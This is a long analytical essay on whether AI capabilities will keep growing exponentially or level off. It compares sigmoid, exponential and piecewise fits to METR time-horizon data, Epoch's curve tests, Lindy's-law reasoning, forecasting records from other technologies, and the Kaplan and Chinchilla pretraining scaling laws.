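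Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. The model came out in November 2025, the same month as the last model in the sample. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included it on 29 January, eleven days before the date on the preprint, but it isn't among the 15 models in the sample. The interval for its horizon, 110 to 1,268 minutes, extends well below 200, so this one result doesn't refute the curve. But it would have counted heavily in a fit to raw time, and would probably have raised the ceiling and moved the inflection point later.

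Later models provide stronger evidence against the S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, which failed within months. METR measured these models on a new suite that raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment would raise the curve's ceiling to a little over five hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary compilation, lists GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

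An S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint remains possible. Ge and colleagues claim less than their headline result suggests. They call continued exponential improvement plausible, say that data alone can't rule out either alternative, and say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They also propose a model with separate curves for base and reasoning ability, which doesn't depend on the single sigmoid. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but keeps the same stated aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

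According to Ge and colleagues, METR had earlier fitted a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and used that to set aside a near-term plateau. That inference is also weak. When the data contain no visible slowdown, sigmoids with very different ceilings look nearly the same over the observed period, so changing a few points can move the estimated inflection point by years. This instability affects both METR's distant estimate and the June 2025 one.

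An Astral Codex Ten essay lists the Pennsylvania fit first among S-curves that forecasters called too early. The others are repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off, and yearly forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off. These examples show that people often expect a trend to start leveling off around the time they make the forecast. But a list of failures can't show how often such forecasts fail. The same essay also describes how the airspeed record did level off, staying at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last engine type.

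Forecasters have also projected curves that were too steep. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a superexponential projection in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. tdko thought in August that this was out of reach, since GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. METR's figure for Opus 4.5, released in November, was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the projection.

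### Four trends with nearly the same fit

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, compares the trends more fairly by fitting them all to the same task results with the same statistical model.

METR first estimates the horizons and then fits a line to them, while the reanalysis does both at once with a Bayesian version of the item-response formula. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a range of values that the analyst considers plausible for each unknown, and updates it with the data. The reanalysis assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It also assumes that an AI model's ability follows a trend over time, plus a separate random part.

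The author tried four shapes for the trend in ability. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic gives superexponential growth, and a power law can curve upward or downward. The fourth shape, a saturating trend, is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

All four versions fit about equally well. Each has a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result, of 0.067. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Their scores on a second measure, which estimates how well each version predicts results left out of the fit, differ by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts for when the 50% horizon will reach a given length differ much more.

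| Trend in ability | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

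The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it to predict when AI could automate coding. The linear and quadratic trends reach the one-month horizon ten months apart and the 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart. The intervals are also too narrow, because the author treated METR's human completion times as exact.

"Almost never" doesn't mean that the data suggest a ceiling below one month, because the estimated position of a ceiling depends heavily on the prior when the data stop well short of it. The author let AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't test how much the results depend on them. Another experiment suggests that they could matter a great deal. When the author fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, the estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

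The power law is somewhat better evidence about the direction of the bend, because it could have shown growth slower than exponential, but the fit came out faster. A straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the author had left out the older measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit well over the whole period. The author then added the older models, and the four fits still scored within about 3 points of one another. All four fit the data poorly around a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024.

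Tomas Korenblit, a data-science student, later fitted a line with one break. The break came in early 2024, and the line was more than seven times as steep afterwards. In a blend of the broken and straight lines, chosen to predict as well as possible, the broken line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two lines fit almost equally well.

The author and METR's statisticians also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The reanalysis distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Difficulty varies so much that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. The hardest tasks lower the success rate on randomly picked tasks, so the 80% horizon is much shorter for random tasks than for average ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the random-task horizon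 is 0.8 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes in METR's original paper.

Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition than the author had assumed, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length. The author withdrew the claim that METR measures average-difficulty tasks, but doubted that its method matches the random-task definition either. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task definition is the right one, but his Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

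Barry suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in METR's estimated task times for real differences in difficulty. He had heard that only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, on tasks with both. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, with anything from 0 to 50% possible. This is a much smaller correction than the reanalysis supports.

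This dispute affects the level of the trend much more than its shape. Under the straight-line trend, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and in October 2030 for random ones. The 20-month difference matters for planning, but it doesn't help determine whether growth will continue.

The saturating trend here is also a different S-curve from the one Ge and colleagues fitted. It levels off in ability, which follows the logarithm of minutes, whereas theirs levels off in minutes. Suppose a horizon starts at 1 minute and will level off at 10,000 minutes. The inflection point is at about 5,000 minutes on the raw scale, but at 100 minutes (the geometric mean of the start and the ceiling) on the logarithmic scale. Two analysts who agree on the ceiling could therefore disagree about whether the inflection point has passed.

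### Epoch's eight curves

Curves that fit past data well often predict badly, so Epoch AI tested its curves on data it hadn't used to fit them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula | Possible changes in speed |
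|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | None |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Faster or slower |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break | Faster or slower |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Faster only |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Faster only |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, p > 1 | Faster only |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | Faster only |
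| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 - t) | Faster only |

Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest part of the record, used it to predict the later part, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. It ran this test on four versions of the data, including one with only models that set a record and one with only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

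On three of the four measures, progress sped up relative to a single line fitted to the data since 2023. Fitting reasoning models, such as o1, separately from the others gave the best predictions on those three. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

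WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work. It also notes that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to reveal a change in speed.

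None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison could not have favored an S-curve. Five of them can only hold steady or accelerate. The comparison still provides some evidence against a slowdown up to early 2026, because the reasoning split and the piecewise line could both have shown slower progress after the break. But it tests whether progress has accelerated rather than whether it will level off.

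The repeated tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. The first cut-offs fall between January 2024 and January 2025, so most of the predictions concern the same event, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch chose to split the models into two kinds after seeing that event, so a forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have used the split. Epoch also says that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering.

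The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests that the acceleration in ECI and in METR's horizon could come from a shared measurement flaw, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The flat result on WeirdML fits that explanation, but it also fits a real acceleration limited to the skills that developers train most.

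If the acceleration in METR's horizon is real, it counts against one kind of S-curve, a single logistic in the horizon measured in minutes. The percentage growth of a logistic falls from the start, so its doubling time can only lengthen, but METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is less than half its estimate since 2019. The sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025 conflicts with this earlier acceleration as well as with the models that passed its ceiling.

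An S-curve in ability avoids this problem because it accelerates on the logarithmic scale until its inflection point. Epoch's result is what we would expect from the first half of that curve, but also from superexponential growth with no sign of a ceiling.

### Forecasting from the age of the trend

When the shape of a trend doesn't settle how long it will last, some forecasters use its age. Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process we know nothing else about will probably last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the era of scaling from 2019, which gives a median of another seven years. Under the usual form of the rule, a trend of age A has a chance of s/(A + s) of ending within the next s years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of ending within two years.

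The answer depends on which trend one is timing. The essay recommends counting from the last change in the trend, and both Korenblit's fit and Epoch's comparison suggest a change in 2024. If the faster trend is about two years old, the chance that it ends within two more years is 50%. It could end in a plateau, but it could also end in a return to the slower growth of 2019 to 2023 or in a further acceleration.

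Astral Codex Ten treats the rule as a default for people who reject detailed models of AI progress, and asks anyone who predicts an early plateau to explain what will cause it. People who expect the exponential to continue for many years need to explain why, too. An epidemiologist can estimate the ceiling of an outbreak from the number of people who can still be infected, long before the growth in cases slows. For AI, similar evidence would have to come from the methods and inputs that produce the gains.

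## Successive methods and stacked S-curves

A technology can keep improving exponentially even though every method behind it levels off, as long as new methods arrive in time. Ge and colleagues built their second model of AI progress on this idea. Their first model, a single sigmoid, failed within months. In the second, progress continues until the latest method levels off.

### Multiplying sigmoids

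The second model assumes that methods multiply each other's effects. Ge and colleagues consider this realistic for language models, because training a model to reason is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much more capable. Their mathematical result depends on this assumption, which they concede still needs validation.

Their theorem covers any number of logistic curves with the same steepness and height and evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product of the curves grows exponentially, and the product of three curves grows at three times the rate of one curve. Between the first and last inflection points, the product keeps growing, but its percentage growth falls as one curve after another levels off. After the last inflection point, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling.

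As an example, three such curves could rise from 0 to 1, with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12. At time 8 the first has reached 0.98, the second 0.5 and the third 0.018, so their product is 0.0088. The table also has a variant in which each factor rises from 1 to 10 with the same inflection points, so a new method makes no difference at first and eventually multiplies capability tenfold.

| Time | Product, factors rising from 0 to 1 | Growth since previous row | Product, factors rising from 1 to 10 | Growth since previous row |
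|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000003 | – | 6.4 | – |
| 6 | 0.00026 | 86-fold | 19 | 3.0-fold |
| 8 | 0.0088 | 34-fold | 63 | 3.3-fold |
| 10 | 0.10 | 12-fold | 185 | 2.9-fold |
| 12 | 0.49 | 4.7-fold | 541 | 2.9-fold |
| 14 | 0.88 | 1.8-fold | 891 | 1.6-fold |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.1-fold | 984 | 1.1-fold |

The growth rate of the product in the theorem falls throughout, because the growth rates of multiplied factors add and the growth rate of a logistic curve always falls. Growth slows even in the middle phase, which the paper calls "squared exponential growth", because the squared quantity is the time left until the last inflection point, and it enters with a minus sign. Taken literally, the theorem can't produce the faster growth that METR has measured since 2024.

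The variant does produce a long exponential. From time 4 to time 12, the product grows about threefold in every step, but by time 12 two of the three methods have nearly reached their limits. Growth then nearly stops within two steps. The earlier growth rates show no sign of this slowdown. A fourth method centred on time 16 would have continued the trend. If it had arrived at time 20 instead, growth would have stalled for about four time units before resuming at the old pace.

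### Base ability times reasoning

The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data has two factors:

h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and d is the release date. Base ability b covers pretraining and later training that doesn't involve reasoning. The reasoning term r counts only for models trained to reason, so for all other models the bracket is 1. Both b and r are sigmoids, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. Because the bracket starts at 1 instead of 0, the fitted model behaves more like the variant in the table than like the theorem, and its predicted growth can speed up when reasoning training is introduced.

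The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved quickly until more scaling became too expensive, and improvements in reasoning then kept the trend going.

I would not put much weight on either date, a reader might fairly say, given how few models lie behind them.

Every model in the sample released after October 2024 can reason, so the later data show only the product of base ability and reasoning, not each factor separately. The inflection point of base ability falls a month after the release of the last model that can't reason. The reasoning curve is based on seven models released over 14 months.

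The June 2026 date still implies a testable prediction. The reasoning curve would then be at half its ceiling, so the reasoning factor could at most double from there. Base ability, already past its own midpoint, could also at most double. On the fitted curve, horizons could therefore never exceed four times their June 2026 level. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the exponential would pass that limit in about February 2027.

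It is too early to judge the prediction about horizons. The fitted model and METR's exponential stay close together until about 3 July 2026, and METR's current suite can't reliably measure the models released since. Both curves were too low even before they diverged. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 138 minutes with a doubling time of seven months gives about 7 hours for early July, or 11 hours on METR's newer suite, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and a month later found those for software engineering much too conservative.

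Epoch's capability index is weak evidence against a June inflection. If the reasoning factor was large, its percentage growth should have fallen by about half by June, and the index should have slowed. The index rose 17 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than its average since September 2024. But it doesn't measure horizons, and of the two models, only GPT-6 Astra came out after June.

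### How often a new method has to arrive

A faster trend uses up each method sooner. If a method multiplies the time horizon by ten before it levels off, it provides 3.3 doublings. Those take 21 months at METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days), but only 10 months at the doubling time since 2024 (89 days). A method that provided a hundredfold gain would last twice as long.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. The last four gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. These shrinking gaps may not reflect a real acceleration, because anyone who compiles such a list remembers recent advances better than old ones of the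 same size, and learning from human feedback may not be as big an advance as deep learning.

The essay argues that new methods will keep coming, even though easy discoveries tend to come first, because the number of researchers is growing. It also argues that developers have little reason to try radical alternatives while scaling works. It predicts that if scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months testing proposals they already had, and then progress would resume. Large computing clusters would speed this up, since most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. This is plausible, but the estimate of a few months is a guess, and no developer has yet had to find a replacement for scaling.

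Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted the history of AI with a sum of logistic waves instead of a product. They found that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and projected a decline around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears. Their data are cumulative counts of well-known AI systems since 1950 and of research papers since 2008, which measure activity in the field more than the systems' capabilities. Exponential growth is also harder to sustain in a sum, where each wave has to be about ten times as tall as the one before to match a product in which each method contributes a factor of ten.

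According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, and each generation improved until it reached its limits. That succession ended, and by this account the record still stands partly because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to build something better. New methods can therefore stop arriving because of weak demand as well as a lack of ideas.

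Solar power, by contrast, kept outgrowing the yearly forecasts that it would level off. Falling prices helped. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980, and their price fell by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation from 1956 to 2013. The limits that forecasters expected were still far away. Two examples can't show which outcome is more common, and writers choose such examples because they are striking.

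### Forecasting records of other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested trends in 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, recorded yearly for 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting a formula only to data available by then, and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed. Repeating this for every possible year gave 37,745 forecast errors.

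Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year, did nearly as well. The square root of the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, started at 0.16–0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. If the logarithms are to base ten, as the paper's chart of errors suggests, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. A more flexible formula fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it.

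Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially too, and when it does, a trend driven by effort looks exactly like one driven by time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The two kinds of trend are also hard to tell apart in AI, because training compute has grown by a steady multiple each year. If compute growth slowed, a forecast based on compute would predict slower progress, while one based on dates would stay the same.

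*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) exam​ines the size of the errors more closely, using data on 53 technologies. Each trend was estimated from five yearly changes, which allowed 8,212 forecasts. In the paper's model, shocks to the cost accumulate instead of fading, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. With m = 5, the two are equal five years ahead.

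The actual forecast errors grew with time as the formula predicts, once the model allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, but up to 11 years ahead the difference could be due to chance. The results include trends that broke, and Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

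This record favours extrapolation over predicting an imminent plateau, though less strongly than it seems. The 53 technologies exclude 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The significance test used each technology's whole record, including the years to be forecast, so a technology that improved briefly and then stalled was more likely to be excluded. The record also tracks falling unit costs, which are different from growing ability.

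Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the sample, the yearly noise in the logarithm of cost was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. METR's horizon has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, faster than anything in the sample. If the pattern held at that speed, a two-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about five in either direction, while the trend itself would rise thirteenfold. That range of error would often include both a marked slowdown and a marked acceleration.

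### The age of a trend as evidence

Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as the default for an unexplained trend. The law uses no data from other technologies. Under it, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more, or about a 22% chance of ending within that time. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the underlying formula in 1993.

Gott argued that an observer has no reason to expect to be at a special moment in a thing's life, and so is equally likely to be at any point between its start and its end. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) showed that this works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on which lifetimes seemed plausible beforehand, after ruling out those shorter than the current age. Gott's formula is then correct only if the prior chance of lasting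 beyond a time T falls in proportion to 1/T, which amounts to having no idea whether such things last days or centuries.

Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. The estimate was 26% if one assumed that every team was equally likely to win each year. They won in 2005. One result proves little, but the second estimate was better founded because it used the structure of the league. AI forecasters also know some of the relevant time scales, such as how long it takes to build data centres.

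The 22% also depends on what "about as long again" means. The essay says a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, but its 22% figure is based on a median of seven more years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead defines Lindy's law by the mean, which leads to a power law with a thinner tail. If the mean remaining life is seven years, the chance of surviving two more is (7/9)², so the chance of ending within that time is 40%. The median remaining life is then 2.9 years.

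The starting date matters about as much, and the essay calls its choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Dating the trend from 2024 raises the figure to 50%, while dating it from the transformer lowers it to 18%, and from modern deep learning in 2010 to 11%. The rule can also be applied to methods. If the last major one arrived two years ago, the chance of another within a year is one in three. Someone who thinks the trend needs a new method soon would find those odds much less reassuring than the 22%.

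A trend also differs from the geyser in the essay's example because it gets harder to continue with age. A geyser needs nothing extra to stay quiet for another year, but seven more years of fourfold annual growth in training compute would require more than 16,000 times as much compute as today. This doesn't refute the rule by itself. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) showed that older things can be expected to last longer even if each of them becomes more fragile over time, as long as we are unsure how fragile they are. Suppose a trend has either a 5% or a 50% chance of ending each year, and both seem equally likely at the start. Its chance of ending within two years is then 42%. After it has survived for seven years, the 50% rate is very unlikely, and the chance that it ends within the next two years falls to 10%. Survival is therefore evidence of durability, but it doesn't show whether there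 is a limit that the trend has not yet come close to.

The strongest reply from the S-curve side, which doesn't depend on the fitted dates, is that if several methods produced the exponential, extending it means predicting inventions that nobody has made yet. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but write that "there is no guarantee that it will continue to be the case". Smooth past growth is weak evidence that those inventions will come, since growth in the worked example was just as smooth until the last method ran out. This argument doesn't date a plateau either, because a method in use may still produce much larger gains than its first two years suggest. Ge and colleagues leave the question of how much a method can still improve to people who know the technology. Their own claim about the first factor, that base models stopped improving quickly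 because more scaling cost too much, can be checked against the gains from pretraining so far.

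## Pretraining: what more data and compute buy

Researchers began measuring the returns to pretraining in detail in 2020, mostly through the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of -ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 means a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because most sentences could continue in several ways.

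### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable weights) to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one factor limited performance, the loss fell as a power law, in proportion to N^(-0.076) for model size N, D^(-0.095) for the number of training tokens D, and C^(-0.050) for compute C. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute lowers it by a little over 3%. The gains are small, but the trends were very regular over more than six orders of magnitude. The researchers saw no flattening at the upper end, though they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

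They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built much larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and analysed the results in three ways. All three analyses suggested that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. The disagreement came partly from the training schedule. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, over the course of a run. Kaplan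 and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, which made short runs look worse than necessary and so understated the value of extra data.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, with a lead of more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

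Their third analysis produced the formula that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Theory for some simple cases suggests exponents of 1/2, which would make the loss fall faster. The decline may be slow because a model learns the common patterns in text early, and the patterns left to learn are increasingly rare.

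Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in those constants. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

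L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This correction strengthened the practical advice. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two analyses. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds when the analysis is perturbed in various ways.

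The exact formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a version in which model size and data interact instead of adding up separately. Both fit one large set of training runs with an R² above 0.99, but the interacting version had a third of the original's error when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting longer training. On the farthest extrapolations, the two did about equally well, and a modified Chinchilla fit beat both. As with METR's horizons, a near-perfect fit to past data does little to show which formula will predict best.

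### A worked example

The table applies the 2022 constants to Chinchilla and to models ten times smaller or larger in both parameters (N) and data (D). Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so each row requires a hundred times as much compute as the one above.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.01 | 0.183 | 0.311 | 2.18 |
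| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss above E, from 0.49 to 0.25, then 0.12, then 0.06. The gain per unit of added compute is about 200 times smaller at each step than at the one before.

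Since the first training run, each added unit of compute has reduced the loss by less than the one before, so the curve is neither exponential nor S-shaped. The loss has a floor, but the curve has no inflection point before it, so there is no date at which returns start to diminish.

With the 2024 constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 instead of 1.94, and scaling both inputs tenfold cuts the part above the floor by 56% instead of 50%. The two versions disagree more about the floor, which rose from 1.69 to 1.82. That increase is about half the improvement that the original formula left for a model like Chinchilla. We therefore know much less about how far pretraining is from its limit than about how quickly the loss is falling. The last two rows also extrapolate far beyond the data, since the runs used to fit the formula stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

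### How growing budgets produce steady progress

Call the part of the loss above the floor R. If a developer divides compute sensibly between size and data, the formula reduces approximately to

R = k·C^(-c)

where k is a constant and c = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15 with the 2022 constants. Now suppose compute grows by a factor of g every year, so that C = C0·g^t. Substituting this gives

R = R0·g^(-ct)

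If compute grows fourfold a year, R shrinks by the same percentage each year, about 19%, and halves in a little over three years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the rate Forethought cites, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. R then falls by about 32% a year and halves in under two years.

Progress can therefore stay steady despite diminishing returns, as long as budgets keep multiplying. If compute only doubled each year, R would fall by 10% a year. If developers instead added the same amount of compute each year, even the percentage fall in R would shrink over time, because going from one unit to two doubles compute, while going from ten to eleven raises it by only 10%.

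### From loss to ability

People buy a model for what it can do. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 is easy to predict, but neither the lower loss nor the formula that predicts it shows whether the model can now fix a bug or check a proof.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to connect compute with ability using models that others had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 base models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. A single number per model, close to a weighted average of its scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97%.

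Within each family, this general ability score S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9:

S = θ·ln C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, S rises by θ·ln g a year, which is why a capability index rises roughly linearly when compute budgets grow exponentially.

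Ruan and colleagues then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task rise linearly with S, which makes the success rate an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. The assumption held up well in their tests. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions. They also predicted several abilities that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because the abilities seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale.

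Suppose the log-odds of solving some problem rise by 2 with every tenfold increase in compute, starting from -6. The success rate then rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, 12%, 50% and 88%. A developer who trains a model at every tenfold step sees a smooth curve, but one who trains only at hundredfold steps sees 0.2%, 12% and 88%, which looks like a breakthrough. Most model families contain only three to five models, so sudden jumps are easy to find. Other researchers have attributed some of these jumps to the choice of metric, such as one that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

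The smooth curve is easier to fit after the fact than to use for forecasting. A forecaster has to know where on the S-curve a task sits, which is hard to estimate when successes are rare. At a success rate of 0.2%, a thousand attempts produce about two successes. The method also works best for abilities that resemble existing tests, and it can't identify a useful task that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

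### Are the returns poor?

Ord argues that the scaling laws, though smooth, are evidence of bad scaling. In the Forethought essay, he rearranges Kaplan's formula, treating the reciprocal of the loss as accuracy, and finds that compute has to rise with the 20th power of the desired accuracy, data with the 11th and parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in methods they consider practical. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that halving the error takes a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another millionfold increase.

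The arithmetic is right for Kaplan's formula, but that formula has no floor, so its error includes the unpredictability of text. With the Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss that a model could remove takes about 90 times as much compute, or about 50 times with the 2024 constants, which is still a large increase. Ord also points out that the Chinchilla curve bends on a chart where a power law would be straight, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. But a floor produces this bend, because the total loss can't keep falling by the same percentage once most of what remains is irreducible.

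This correction doesn't undermine Ord's point that better algorithms have lowered the cost without changing the shape of the curve. A method that raised α and β to 1/2 would change the shape. Scaling model size and data tenfold would then remove 68% of the reducible loss instead of about 50%, and the advantage would compound with each further tenfold increase. Ord thinks such methods may exist, because people learn to think without reading the entire internet.

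Ord also provides much of the argument for scaling. Loss is a technical measure, and a model's value could rise far faster than its accuracy. Budgets were also so small when researchers first noticed the scaling laws that companies could afford to multiply them thousands of times. If financial returns grow proportionally faster than spending, it makes sense for a few companies to invest as much as they can, which is roughly what has happened.

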